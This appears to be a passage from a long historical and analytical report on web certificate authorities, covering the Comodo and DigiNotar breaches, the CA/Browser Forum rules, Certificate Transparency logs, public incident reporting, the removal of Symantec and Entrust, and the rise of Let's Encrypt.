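On 15 March 2011 an attacker broke into the account of a company that checked applicants on Comodo's behalf. Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) lists nine false certificates across seven domains, including Google's and Yahoo's login pages, Skype, Microsoft's login.live.com and Mozilla's site for browser add-ons. Comodo discovered the attack almost immediately and revoked all nine. It knew of only one that the attacker had definitely received, and saw no sign that anyone had used the certificates after revocation. Comodo concluded that a state was probably responsible, based on circumstantial evidence such as the attacker's Iranian internet addresses and choice of communication sites over banks.

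Mozilla learned of the attack on the evening of 16 March and built a list of the false certificates into Firefox so that the browser would reject them. It released the update on 22 March and said nothing publicly until then, a decision it soon called wrong. Its *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) also says that Mozilla did not advise users to stop trusting Comodo altogether, because much of the legitimate web might have stopped working. A well-run authority keeps its root, the master key that browsers trust, in reserve and uses it only to approve intermediate keys, which then sign the websites' certificates. A browser can then block one intermediate and leave the others working. Mozilla could not do this because Comodo had signed the nine false certificates directly from a root, which had also directly signed 85,440 other public certificates, according to figures that Asghari and colleagues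 cite.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a small Dutch certificate authority with a large share of the Dutch government's business. An intruder entered its systems in June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Investigators found 531 false certificates, for names including Google, Facebook, Microsoft's update service and the CIA. SecurityWeek reported that the intruder had controlled all eight of the company's certificate servers and altered the logs, so there may have been more.

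The attackers used one of the certificates, for google.com, to redirect people in Iran to fake versions of Google's sites and read what they sent. iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt* puts the number of affected internet addresses at 298,140, though this is not a count of people. Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) says the confidential Gmail traffic of hundreds of thousands of Iranians was probably intercepted. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists as the first problem that DigiNotar did not promptly tell its customers or the authorities about the breach.

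DigiNotar had passed periodic audits by well-known accounting firms against European standards. Yet forensic investigators found that it lacked thirty critical software updates, kept inadequate logs, had no antivirus software and protected all its systems with one weak password. Such audits mainly check whether a company has the prescribed procedures. They need not include a penetration test, in which a hired expert tries to break in. A complaint published on ritter.vg in the spring had said that audits were likely to gloss over such details. DigiNotar's audits therefore met the condition of checkable compliance only formally.

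On 2 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar's certificates. According to De Tomas Colatin's *DigiNotar (2011)*, nobody could be sure that all the false certificates had been found, so browser makers blocked every certificate the company had ever issued. DigiNotar went bankrupt the same month. It had lost its main market and its place in the browsers at almost the same time, so it is hard to say which loss bankrupted it, but no authority could sell website certificates that every major browser rejected. Its customers, who had done nothing wrong, had about a week to find and replace tens of thousands of certificates, and Dutch officials acknowledged the risk of a large-scale blackout of government services.

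Asghari and colleagues suspect that DigiNotar's size helps explain why browser makers removed it and spared larger authorities. Mozilla's stated worry about breaking websites supports this view. But the Comodo and DigiNotar breaches also differed in other ways. Comodo detected its attacker quickly, reported him and kept control of its own keys, whereas DigiNotar lost control of its servers and kept quiet. The comparison does show that removing an authority is more disruptive the larger it is. Browser makers later removed much larger authorities, with the help of public certificate logs.

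### Whether the breaches produced the rules

Both breaches came after the Forum had written at least sixteen drafts, so they cannot explain why the work began, but they probably help explain how it ended. Four weeks after the Comodo attack, Davidson (2011) published Draft 30 for comment in *CA/Browser Forum releases draft SSL Baseline Requirements for public input*. The previous September, Markham could share Draft 16 only by private email. Davidson acknowledged gaps in key areas but wanted to adopt what members had already agreed on, and asked that anything likely to cause a long delay be left for a later version. The Forum adopted Draft 50 on 22 November 2011, less than three months after DigiNotar's collapse, and announced it in December.

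The final rules also added a separate section on issuing certificates from a root, with a near-total ban on using a root to sign a website's certificate, as Comodo had done. Draft 16 had no such section, and the April draft apparently didn't either, judging by the section numbers that ritter.vg quotes from it. *New Baseline Requirements Draft available* (2011) reports that the drafters were also rewriting the section on audits in May. None of this proves what members were thinking, and the Forum might have finished in 2011 anyway. But the sequence suggests that outside pressure can speed up and sharpen an agreement that the parties already want for other reasons, which is a weaker role than the sixth condition gives it.

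### What an authority must do

The CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted Certificates* (2011) took effect on 1 July 2012. Their central rule was that an authority must confirm that the applicant controlled the domain name or had permission to use it. An authority that did this by email had to write to a contact listed in the domain's registration or to one of five standard addresses, such as admin@ or webmaster@ followed by the domain name, and anyone who could read that mailbox could approve the certificate. Authorities could also use methods that the rules did not describe. Davidson gave one reason for this in a comment made during the drafting and quoted by ritter.vg: several American patents covered ways of validating domains, and the Forum did not want to force authorities to infringe them.

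If the certificate also names an organisation, the authority must verify the organisation's identity through a government agency, a reliable database, a site visit or a letter from someone like an accountant or lawyer. It must start investigating a complaint about a certificate within 24 hours, and must revoke a certificate within 24 hours of getting evidence that someone has stolen its key. An authority may hire others to check applicants but remains fully responsible for their work. Any account that can directly cause a certificate to be issued must require more than a password to log in.

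An independent auditor must examine each authority at least once a year under a recognised scheme. The main ones are WebTrust, from the American and Canadian accounting institutes, and the standards of ETSI, a European standards body. The authority must publish the auditor's report, but it may leave out findings that do not affect the overall opinion. Every quarter, the authority must itself check a random sample of at least 3% of its new certificates. The first version included little on network security. The Forum promised more, and separate network security requirements took effect in January 2013.

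One clause in the rules shows that browser makers had more bargaining power than certificate authorities. Authorities may limit what they owe to website owners and users who suffer a loss, but all except government authorities must cover the losses of any browser maker that faces a claim over their certificates.

### Rules without an enforcer

The Baseline Requirements state on their first page that they are not mandatory "unless and until" software makers adopt and enforce them. The CA/Browser Forum is an unincorporated association and cannot punish anyone. DigiCert (2021), itself an authority, explains that the Forum cannot grant exceptions either. The Forum therefore asked browser makers to put the rules into their root programs and audit bodies to test for them. Once a root program requires compliance, the rules bind every authority that wants a place in that browser, including those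 outside the Forum. Thirteen authorities that together issued more than 94% of valid public certificates had committed to the rules by the time of the Forum's announcement in December.

To change the rules, a proposal needs the votes of two thirds of the certificate authorities and a majority of the browser makers. In November 2011 the Forum had 40 authorities and seven browser makers as members. If all had voted under this rule, 14 authorities or four browser makers could have blocked a proposal.

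The authorities' veto is weaker than the browser makers', because a browser maker that loses a vote can still write the rule into its own root program, as Apple did in 2020 over certificate lifetimes. Authorities have no comparable option. Browser makers still benefit from the votes, since the authorities know which checks are workable and are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. DigiCert, an authority with an obvious interest in the matter, considers the Forum's process imperfect but generally better than browser makers acting alone.

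### The patent policy and the members who left

The CA/Browser Forum adopted a patent policy after it had written its rules. *Ballot 67* (2012) put the policy into effect on 8 April 2012 and gave members 60 days to sign it and disclose relevant patents, including any that covered the existing rules. Like W3C's policy, it provided for royalty-free licences and let members exclude particular patents. Members who did not sign would lose their membership. Members extended the deadline in June but rejected a further delay at the end of July.

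Entrust, one of the Forum's founders, refused to sign. Moses (2012), in *Entrust/IPR policy explained*, gave three reasons. First, Entrust had spent heavily on patents for managing certificates and saw the policy as a coercive attempt to reduce their value. Second, listing every patent it wanted to exclude would burden a small company. Third, the policy would bind unrelated companies that belonged to Entrust's private equity owner. Bargaining theory predicts the first reason from a firm with patents to license. The third suggests that poor drafting drove away firms that might otherwise have signed.

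The two sides disagreed about how many members had left. Moses put it at about 40%. Dean Coclin of Symantec told SecurityWeek (*Dispute Over Intellectual Property Rules Divides CA/Browser Forum*) that 33 of the 49 listed members had signed and that eight of the others had never taken part. On his figures, a third of all members had left but only a fifth of the active ones. *Revoking Membership* (Rowley, 2012) lists 18 firms, although one of them had signed. The list includes two of the seven software makers, KDE and Research in Motion (the maker of the BlackBerry), but not Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla or Opera.

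That limited the damage from the departures. Entrust still had to follow the Baseline Requirements for browsers to accept its certificates, and had given up only its vote on them. But it also avoided promising to license its patents royalty-free, the same gap that W3C's policy leaves open for outsiders. *Revised Draft of IPR Policy and Resolution* (Wilson, 2012) reports that by October 2012 a working group had redrafted the forum's policy to meet the objections of Entrust and others, while changing as little as possible to avoid losing those who had already signed.

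## 2011 to 2026: Public logs, public incident reports and the removal of certificate authorities

The Baseline Requirements set out what an authority had to check before issuing a certificate, but they gave outsiders no way to see which certificates it had issued. Google learned of DigiNotar's false google.com certificate only after attackers had used it in Iran. Google's engineers responded by designing a public record of every certificate. One of the engineers was Ben Laurie, the Apache developer who had complained about Netscape's SSL patent.

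*Certificate Transparency*, Laurie's article in the magazine acmqueue, explains why Google rejected the alternatives. One was pinning, in which a website tells browsers in advance which certificates to accept. Pinning exposed the DigiNotar attack because Chrome contained the correct values for Google's own sites, but a website that loses its key stays unreachable until the pin expires. Notaries, which are servers that scan the web and record which certificates each site uses, cannot distinguish a false certificate from one the owner has just installed. Storing the information in the domain name system would have shifted trust to the companies that register domain names, and Laurie thought their security record was worse than the authorities'. He wanted a scheme that barely slowed page loads, required no decisions from users and did not create another organisation that everyone had to trust.

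### From application to browser

Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, the technical specification, describe a system built on append-only logs, which are public lists that accept new entries but never change or delete old ones. Most certificates go through these steps:

1. The authority checks the applicant as before, then prepares a precertificate, a signed copy of the planned certificate with a deliberate fault that stops browsers from accepting it.
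2. It sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log confirms that the signature traces back to an authority it recognises, which keeps out spam.
3. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, a promise to add the entry within a fixed period.
4. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the website.
5. A browser that connects to the website looks for valid timestamps and refuses the connection if they are missing.
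6. The domain's owner, or a monitoring service, reads the new log entries and looks for certificates that the owner never ordered.

An authority cannot disown a precertificate as a mere draft, because the specification treats a misissued precertificate as a misissued certificate.

The promise in step 3 was a concession to the authorities. Google first wanted each certificate to carry proof that it was already in the log. But a log needs copies in several places to stay available, and after a fault those copies could take hours or even days to agree on the order of new entries. The authorities refused to delay sales that long. The log can sign a promise in less than a millisecond, although it must first store the certificate safely.

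The concession created a new risk, which ImperialViolet (2012), the blog of the specification's co-author Adam Langley, describes as a log promising to publish something and then not doing so. Requiring timestamps from several independent logs reduces that risk, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden must then control the authority and all of those logs, or their keys. Laurie's plan called for at least two logs per certificate, rising to five for certificates that lasted more than 39 months.

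### How a Merkle tree proves that an entry is there

A cryptographic hash turns any piece of data into a short string, here 32 bytes long, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result. A Merkle tree applies hashes in layers. The log hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those in pairs, until a single value remains, called the root. (It has nothing to do with the root keys of certificate authorities.) With eight certificates, whose hashes are a to h, the tree looks like this:

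```
                 root
            /            \
        abcd              efgh
       /    \            /    \
     ab      cd        ef      gh
    /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
   a    b  c    d    e    f  g    h
```

Suppose a browser needs to check that the fourth certificate is in the log. It can compute d from the certificate itself, so the log needs to supply only c, ab and efgh. The browser hashes c with d to get cd, then ab with cd to get abcd, then abcd with efgh to get the root. If the result matches the log's signed, published root, the certificate must be in the tree. If the certificate had been left out, the log's operator would need to find three values that produced the right root, which is as hard as breaking the hash function.

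Proving that an entry is in a log of eight entries takes three hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, a proof for a log with a billion entries needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Downloading the hash of every entry would take 32 gigabytes.

The same structure lets anyone check that nobody has altered old entries. If the log held four certificates yesterday, with the root abcd, and added four more today, it supplies their combined hash, efgh. Anyone can then combine abcd and efgh and check that the result matches today's root. For a billion entries, this proof never needs more than 31 hashes. The log signs each root, so if it deletes an entry, the signed roots are evidence of the deletion.

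The mathematics doesn't stop a log's operator from showing one tree to the victims of an attack and another to everyone else. Laurie suggested that browsers and websites exchange the roots they had seen, but this scheme, which he called gossip, never came into general use. Users therefore still rely to some extent on separate log operators not to conspire.

### Who runs the logs, and why the authorities went along

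*A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, a 2019 paper by Serrano, Hadan and Camp, used figures from logs run by Google, the network company Cloudflare, and two large certificate authorities, DigiCert and Sectigo (formerly Comodo). These firms were recording one another's certificates. On its website, the Certificate Transparency project invites any organisation with the technical skill to run a log.

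Google used Chrome to press certificate authorities into logging their certificates publicly. From 2015, Chrome withheld the green address bar from new EV certificates that were not in the logs, which threatened the authorities' most expensive product. Chrome extended the requirement to all new certificates at the end of April 2018. Apple followed that October and Firefox in 2025. Logging also takes an authority little effort, since it is an automated request, and the logs let each authority examine its rivals' work. An employee of Sectigo, a certificate authority, helped write the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, published in 2021. Still, the order of events suggests that Google's power to exclude was the main reason the authorities complied, and that their own interest made compliance easier.

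Logs shorten the time that misconduct stays hidden, and that time is decisive in the repeated game described earlier. The attack in Iran came to light about seven weeks after DigiNotar's first false certificate. If one round of the game lasts a week, cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.91 when detection takes seven weeks, compared with 0.5 when it takes one. DigiNotar was the victim of an attack and did not cheat, so this is only an illustration, but the same calculation applies to an authority that skips verification.

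Somebody still has to check the logs to detect an unauthorised certificate. Fina, a Croatian authority that Microsoft trusted but Google, Apple and Mozilla did not, issued 12 unauthorised certificates for Cloudflare's public internet address 1.1.1.1 between February 2024 and August 2025. The certificates were in public logs, and Cloudflare runs both logs and a monitoring service, but it did not notice them until outsiders reported them in September 2025.

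### Public incident reports

A log entry can show that an authority broke a rule but not why. Browser makers therefore require a written explanation, which most authorities file in Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker. The format comes from the Common CA Database (CCADB), a register that several root programs set up so that authorities could report to all of them in one place. CCADB policy requires authorities that want a place in a participating program to keep their entries current (CCADB, 2026).

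CCADB's *Incident Reporting Guidelines* define an incident as any failure to meet the Baseline Requirements, the database's policy, a root program's policy or the authority's own published policies. An authority that promises more than the common rules require must therefore report any failure to keep that promise. Mozilla's *CA/Responding To An Incident* adds that minor incidents deserve reports as prompt and thorough as serious ones.

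| Time limit | What the authority must do |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | Revoke certificates if someone has the key or if the check of the domain was unreliable |
| 72 hours | File a preliminary report |
| 5 days | Revoke certificates that break the rules in less dangerous ways |
| 14 days | File the full report |
| Every week until closure | Report progress and answer questions |

An authority that learns some of its certificates contain a wrongly formatted field should stop issuing from the affected system at once. It must file a preliminary report within 72 hours and revoke the certificates within five days, even if no attacker could exploit the mistake. If it learns that someone has stolen a website's key, it must revoke the certificate within 24 hours. Mozilla's *CA/Vulnerability Disclosure* also requires a separate notice to Mozilla within 24 hours for a serious security vulnerability.

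The full report must include a timeline, an analysis of the root cause and a list of remedies. Mozilla wants the timeline to go back to the change in software or procedure that led to the problem, and it wants the authority to explain why its own tests missed the fault. In one of Mozilla's model reports, the Greek authority HARICA keeps asking "why" until it reaches an underlying cause. Unmitigated Risk's *Incident Response Done Right* dates the 72-hour and 14-day limits to guidelines that took effect in March 2025. An earlier revision came in 2023. Dickson (2024) wrote in *Further Improving the CCADB Incident Reporting Guidelines (FEEDBACK REQUESTED)* that some reports had become more useful since that revision, but that browser makers still wanted better ones.

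Anyone may question a certificate authority about its incident report, and the authority must respond within a week. Questions come from root program staff, researchers, employees of rival authorities and unpaid enthusiasts. They also question browser makers. Shaver (2024), in *Mozilla delayed revocation incident expectations*, asked Mozilla how much an authority must disclose about customers who ask it to delay revocation.

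Gable (2023), in *Draft proposal for overhauling the CCADB Incident Reporting Requirements*, assumes that incidents happen and "that can be okay", provided the certificate authority finds and fixes the cause. The guidelines likewise put the quality of reports above their number. But some readers of the reports can end the authority's business, so reporting candidly takes some courage even at an authority that avoids blaming its staff.

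### The deadline that authorities keep missing

Until 2018, an authority had to revoke a certificate within 24 hours for any of 15 problems. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018) moved many of these problems to a five-day limit, because they posed no immediate threat and some website owners could not replace their certificates in a day. *Reasons for Revoking a Subscriber Certificate*, the section of the Baseline Requirements that sets both limits, exempts very short-lived certificates from the five-day rule.

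Five days proved too short for some customers as well. The CA/Browser Forum's slides *Revocation Timelines* (2024) list banks, medical devices, aviation, telecommunications and energy among the systems that immediate revocation may disrupt. They also mention Heartbleed, a 2014 software flaw that exposed websites' secret keys and forced the revocation of certificates on a huge scale. An industry that habitually makes exceptions for harmless errors may not be ready to revoke certificates quickly when another flaw like Heartbleed appears.

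Mozilla has become stricter about delayed revocation. Wayne Thayer (2019) wrote in *Updated Revocation Best Practices* that Mozilla did not mean to cause new problems by forcing immediate revocation where there was no urgent danger. Wilson (2024) rejected longer deadlines in *Proposal for an Interim Policy to Address Delayed Revocation* but accepted some exceptional delays for the time being. Critics called a plan to move websites whose certificates were revoked late to 90-day certificates unworkable, and *MRSP 3.0*, a later proposal for Mozilla's root store policy, omitted it. Under the rules in force since September 2025, authorities must warn customers not to use public certificates on systems that cannot tolerate quick revocation, require customers' cooperation in their contracts and rehearse a mass revocation every year.

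Mozilla grants no exceptions to its revocation deadlines, but an authority can still choose to miss one and explain why. It must then file a second report, and its auditor must list the delay as a finding. *Dossier*, a CA/Browser Forum tool presented in October 2025, automatically compares revocation records with the deadlines, so late revocations have become harder to overlook.

DigiCert faced this choice in July 2024, when it discovered that one of its methods of checking domains had been faulty for about five years. The fault affected some 83,000 certificates, which DigiCert was required to revoke within 24 hours. One customer, a health-payments company, obtained a court order against revocation, and DigiCert gave some operators of critical services several extra days. According to Mozilla's tracker entry for the delay, *DigiCert: Delayed revocation of 1910322*, Chrome's staff told DigiCert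 that they had no authority to grant exceptions to rules that no single organisation owned. They left DigiCert to weigh the risks and required it to file a report if it delayed.

### What the incident record contains

Serrano and colleagues read more than 1,300 entries, most of them from Bugzilla, and kept 379 that documented a failure by an authority, a reseller or an auditor. The incidents run from 2001 to the start of February 2019. In 146 cases (39%) the certificates contained information that broke the Baseline Requirements, and another 39 incidents involved faulty systems for announcing revocations. Only 12 definitely involved certificates issued to an impostor or other unauthorised party, and 18 more may have. Software bugs caused 24% of the incidents, and misreading or overlooking the rules caused 18%. In 52 cases, about 14%, the authority had put its own business or testing plans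 ahead of a rule it knew about.

The number of incidents tripled from 45 in 2016 to 135 in 2017. Serrano and colleagues suggest that this reflects chronic difficulties at the authorities, but they also say that public logs and free programs that check certificates for errors made faults much easier to find. They cite research showing that misissuance itself had fallen sharply. Better detection therefore probably explains most of the increase.

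Certificate authorities disclosed only 67 of the 379 incidents themselves. The self-reported share rose from 8% in 2017 to 31% in 2018, and reached 55% (12 of 22) in January 2019, though that last figure covers a single month. The rise fits the idea that an authority has more reason to report a fault when others are likely to discover it anyway.

Raw incident counts are a poor guide to which authorities were careless, so the last column below divides each authority's incidents by the number of its unexpired certificates that Serrano and colleagues found in the logs in March 2019.

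| Authority | Incidents | Self-reported | Unexpired certificates | Incidents per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiCert | 60 | 22 | 12.6 million | 4.8 |
| Comodo (Sectigo) | 21 | 3 | 27.9 million | 0.8 |
| Entrust | 8 | 6 | 98,000 | 81 |
| GoDaddy | 8 | 2 | 2.5 million | 3.2 |
| Let's Encrypt | 7 | 4 | 92.3 million | 0.1 |

DigiCert has by far the most incidents, but Entrust has by far the most relative to its size. The ratios of incidents to certificates are rough, because one incident may involve a single certificate or thousands, and because the certificates were counted at one point in time while the incidents accumulated over years. Entrust also tied for the highest rate of self-reporting in the study, at 75%.

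Abbott, Blasio and colleagues (2025), in *PKI Incident Reporting Trends*, extended the work to 597 Bugzilla reports. They also concluded that the system needs systematic improvement. But their sample ends in December 2021, before the current reporting rules and Entrust's removal.

### Symantec, 2015 to 2018

Browser makers had removed authorities since DigiNotar, but none that a large part of the web relied on. SSLMate, a certificate monitoring company, includes CNNIC in its list of removed authorities. CNNIC, a Chinese authority, let an unqualified company issue certificates for any website. That company forged certificates for Google, and browsers stopped trusting CNNIC in 2015. They also stopped trusting WoSign, also Chinese, after it concealed its purchase of another authority and backdated certificates to evade a ban on an old hash function.

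Symantec was far bigger, accounting for more than 30% of valid certificates in January 2015 by Google's count. On 14 September that year, its subsidiary Thawte issued EV precertificates for google.com that Google had not requested. Within three days, Google had found them in the public logs and Symantec had revoked them. Symantec said employees had been testing its systems, and it dismissed those responsible.

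Symantec's initial report counted 23 test certificates, but Google's engineers searched the logs and found more within minutes. Symantec looked again and identified another 164 certificates for 76 registered domains, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains. In October 2015 Google required Symantec to log every new certificate from 1 June 2016, well before it required the same of other authorities.

That requirement helped Andrew Ayer, the founder of SSLMate, find suspicious Symantec certificates in the logs in January 2017. Inquiries led to CrossCert, a Korean company that checked applicants on Symantec's behalf. Symantec said that 127 certificates were at fault. In March, Google put the figure at 30,000 or more, and Symantec called Google's claims exaggerated and misleading. Symantec had counted only the certificates that investigators had shown to be wrong, while Google had counted every certificate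 issued through partners whose checks Symantec had failed to supervise properly, since nobody could now say which of those were sound. Google's count makes more sense because a certificate's whole value lies in the checking, but no evidence suggested that the 30,000 certificates were in the wrong hands.

Google first proposed to shorten the life of Symantec's certificates step by step and to withdraw the EV label at once. After months of public discussion, with Mozilla taking part, it settled on a staged removal:

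| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2017 | Another authority's systems take over the issuing of new Symantec certificates |
| April 2018 | Chrome 66 rejects certificates issued before 1 June 2016 |
| October 2018 | Chrome 70 rejects everything else from Symantec's old systems |

The oldest certificates were distrusted first because Symantec had not been required to log them all, so outsiders could not tell what else it had issued. Symantec chose to leave the business, and in August 2017 it agreed to sell its certificate division to DigiCert for about $950 million in cash and a stake of roughly 30% in DigiCert. The sale closed on 31 October. Customers could get replacement certificates from DigiCert under the old brands.

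Removing Symantec in stages addressed the worry that had protected Comodo in 2011, that removing a large authority would break much of the web. The process took about 19 months from Google's first proposal to the last step. Even then, Mozilla postponed its final step in October 2018 because more than 1% of the million most visited websites still had not replaced their Symantec certificates. Because of its size, Symantec got time and a good price for its business, while DigiNotar got neither.

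### Entrust, 2024

Entrust refused to sign the CA/Browser Forum's patent policy in 2012 but later rejoined the forum. In March 2024 it emerged that more than 26,000 of its EV certificates lacked a required link to its policy document. The flaw endangered nobody, but Entrust at first kept issuing the faulty certificates, argued that they need not be revoked and then missed the deadline for revoking many of them. Critics in Bugzilla compared its explanations with promises it had made after earlier incidents. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) traces persistent problems back to 2020. In May, Mozilla asked Entrust for a full account of its failures and found the first answer inadequate.

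On 27 June 2024, Google announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. Google cited six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress. Chrome's policy requires that a certificate authority's benefit to users exceed the risk of trusting it, and Google judged that Entrust no longer met this requirement.

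Chrome removed Entrust much more gently than it had removed Symantec. It went on accepting Entrust certificates with log timestamps up to 11 November 2024 until they expired, and showed a full-page warning for later ones. To enforce that cutoff safely, Chrome needed a timestamp from someone other than the authority, because a dishonest authority can write any date into a certificate, as WoSign had done. Certificate Transparency had thus made it less disruptive to exclude an authority, as well as faster to detect problems. Google could not apply the same method in Chrome on the iPhone, because Apple's policies prevent Chrome there from using Google's list of trusted authorities.

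Entrust blamed a misreading of the Forum's rules. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (Wilkinson, 2024), its chief executive called the decision disappointing but acknowledged what had led to it. In a separate statement, quoted in Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*, he assured customers that the events had had "no security implications". That may be true of the certificates, but Google based its case on how Entrust had behaved after each mistake. Mozilla announced in July that it would also remove Entrust, with a cutoff at the end of November. Entrust began reselling another authority's certificates, and in January 2025 Sectigo agreed to buy Entrust's public certificate business.

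Google used the same method on 30 May 2025, when it announced that Chrome would reject certificates issued after 31 July by Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Its reasons were much the same as for Entrust.

### Whether browser makers judge their own cause

Serrano and colleagues call the owners of root programs "judge, jury and executioner". Google helps write the common rules, investigates breaches and decides the penalty. It then enforces the penalty through Chrome, which held about 68% of the desktop browser market in early 2019. Google also owns Google Trust Services, which competes for the customers of any authority that Chrome removes. Microsoft's contract with authorities lets it end their participation at its discretion, and Apple and Mozilla reserve the same right. A removed authority has no independent body to appeal to.

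Google replies that it enforces rules the authorities themselves voted for and that it cannot waive them for anyone. This is a fair answer to complaints about revocation deadlines, but it does less to justify removing an authority. The Baseline Requirements do not set the number of failures that warrants removal. Google made that decision under its own test, which weighs benefit against risk, and described the result as its opinion. Participants on Mozilla's mailing list have made a similar complaint, objecting that Mozilla's revocation proposals belonged in the Forum.

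The public record gives better grounds for confidence. Outsiders found many of the faults at Symantec and Entrust, and both companies had to answer questions in public long before browsers stopped trusting their certificates. Mozilla, which sells no certificates, reached the same conclusions as Google, but it isn't fully independent because most of its income comes from Google's payments for search traffic. Google Trust Services files incident reports in the same tracker, and Mozilla lists one of them as an example of good practice. None of this proves that Chrome would remove Google's own certificate authority if it behaved as Entrust did.

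The clearest commercial winners were other certificate sellers. DigiCert bought Symantec's certificate business, and Sectigo bought Entrust's. In *The Entrust Distrust Webinar*, DigiCert courted Entrust's customers by citing the thousands of customers it had helped after Symantec's removal. Google told affected websites to choose any other authority on Chrome's list and did not steer them to its own authority.

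A browser maker also takes a risk when it acts alone. If Firefox blocks certificates that Chrome accepts, its users will see broken websites and may switch browsers. This risk restrains Mozilla more than Google, because few website owners can ignore Chrome. Serrano and colleagues warn that authorities can survive misconduct when root programs disagree.

Unequal treatment is harder to rule out. In 2024 DigiCert missed the deadline for revoking certificates affected by a fault in domain checking, which matters more for security than a missing link, yet it was not removed. Google can argue that this was one episode rather than six years of unkept promises, and the guidelines put the quality of a response above the number of incidents. But DigiCert was a far larger authority, so removing it would have caused browser users much more disruption. A published threshold would make it easier to tell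 which of these reasons explains the decision, though it would also show authorities how much misconduct they could commit without being removed.

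## 2013 to 2026: Free certificates and the votes on certificate lifetimes

Public logs helped browser makers catch a careless certificate authority, but in 2015 between 55% and 70% of page loads were still unencrypted. In *Let's Encrypt*, Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019) blame the price of certificates and the effort they required. The five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a single-domain certificate, and installing it often took an administrator more than an hour. About one certificate in five expired before anyone renewed it.

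In 2012 Alex Halderman at the University of Michigan and Peter Eckersley at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) were designing a protocol for issuing certificates automatically, while Josh Aas and Eric Rescorla at Mozilla were planning a free certificate authority. The two groups joined forces in May 2013 and founded the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt. Let's Encrypt issued its first certificate in September 2015 and opened to the public that December.

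### Who paid for it

Mozilla, EFF, the network equipment maker Cisco, and Akamai, which delivers web pages for other companies, promised Let's Encrypt its first money in late 2014. Let's Encrypt also needed browsers to accept its certificates, but a new root can take years to reach most phones, and buying one that browsers already trusted would have cost between $1 million and $8 million. ISRG instead made a deal with IdenTrust, an established authority, which used its own trusted key to vouch for Let's Encrypt's. By August 2018, all the major root programs had accepted ISRG's own root.

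None of the founding sponsors depended on selling certificates, so they met the condition of earning their profits elsewhere. Their exact motives can only be inferred. Datadog, a software company that became a sponsor in 2026, said that encryption should be the default everywhere, according to Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt Builds ClickHouse Data Warehouse as Hickory DNS Ships Security Release* (2026). Web hosting firms had a more concrete reason to want free certificates, which let them encrypt every customer's website without arranging a payment for each one.

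Let's Encrypt was also cheap to run. ISRG spent about $3.0 million in 2018, and corporate sponsors supplied 83% of its funding. That budget would have bought about 17,000 certificates at the 2015 average price, while Let's Encrypt had 91 million valid certificates in January 2019. When a shared service costs this little, a few sponsors can fund it even if thousands of other beneficiaries pay nothing.

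The established sellers lost less than one might expect. The average price at the same five firms rose slightly between 2015 and 2019, to $185. Over 83% of the 100 most visited websites still used certificates that named an organisation, which Let's Encrypt does not issue.

### How software proves control of a website

Let's Encrypt relies on the Automated Certificate Management Environment (ACME), a protocol that the IETF later adopted as a standard. The website's owner installs a program that speaks ACME, such as EFF's Certbot. The usual exchange goes like this:

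1. The program creates a pair of keys and registers the public one with Let's Encrypt as its account.
2. It orders a certificate for a domain name.
3. Let's Encrypt replies with a random token and a choice of tests.
4. The program puts a file containing the token at an agreed location on the website.
5. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. If the token is correct, whoever placed the order controls the website.
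6. The program sends the website's public key, and Let's Encrypt signs a certificate for it.

To renew, the program orders another certificate. The program can also pass the test by putting the token in the domain name system, which Let's Encrypt requires for certificates that cover every subdomain.

Nobody at Let's Encrypt can issue a certificate by hand or make an exception, which rules out failures like those at the companies that checked applicants for Comodo and Symantec. But automation has its own weaknesses. An attacker who can reroute internet traffic may pass the test for someone else's website. In early 2018 the researcher Franz Rosén found that one of the tests let customers of some hosting firms obtain certificates for other customers' domains. Let's Encrypt disabled the test immediately and eventually replaced it. A fraudster who registers a misleading domain name also passes,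 because ACME checks only who controls the name.

Earlier authorities had offered free certificates or some automation, but none had combined the two. Aas and colleagues argue that each depends on the other. An authority cannot give away millions of certificates if its staff must handle each one, and a program cannot renew certificates unattended for years if the credit card paying for them might expire.

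### How much of the encrypted web is its doing

By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued 57% of all valid certificates that browsers trusted. Its share was much smaller among busy websites. It supplied certificates to 35% of the encrypted sites in the top million but 5% of those in the top thousand, and its certificates were used in under 4% of the secure connections made by users of Firefox's test version.

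The share of page loads using encryption roughly doubled in the four years after Let's Encrypt launched, to between 72% and 95% depending on the platform, but Let's Encrypt was not the only cause. Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 consistently popular websites, of which 62,142 had no encryption in September 2015 and 20,362 had none in January 2019. By then, Let's Encrypt served 30,229 of the sites. Even if all of those had been unencrypted before, they would account for only 72% of the decline in unencrypted sites, and many popular sites had switched from another authority. The evidence that Let's Encrypt increased encryption is stronger for small websites, where hosting firms turned it on for customers who had never asked for it.

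The non-profit's director, Aas, wrote in *A Note from our Executive Director* (2025) that over 95% of page loads were encrypted in many parts of the world, up from 39% when the project began. Let's Encrypt served more than 750 million websites by November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt Wins €1M for Post-Quantum Certificates as It Marks 12 Years* (2026). W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Let's Encrypt for websites* (2026) found that 60.7% of all websites used it in January.

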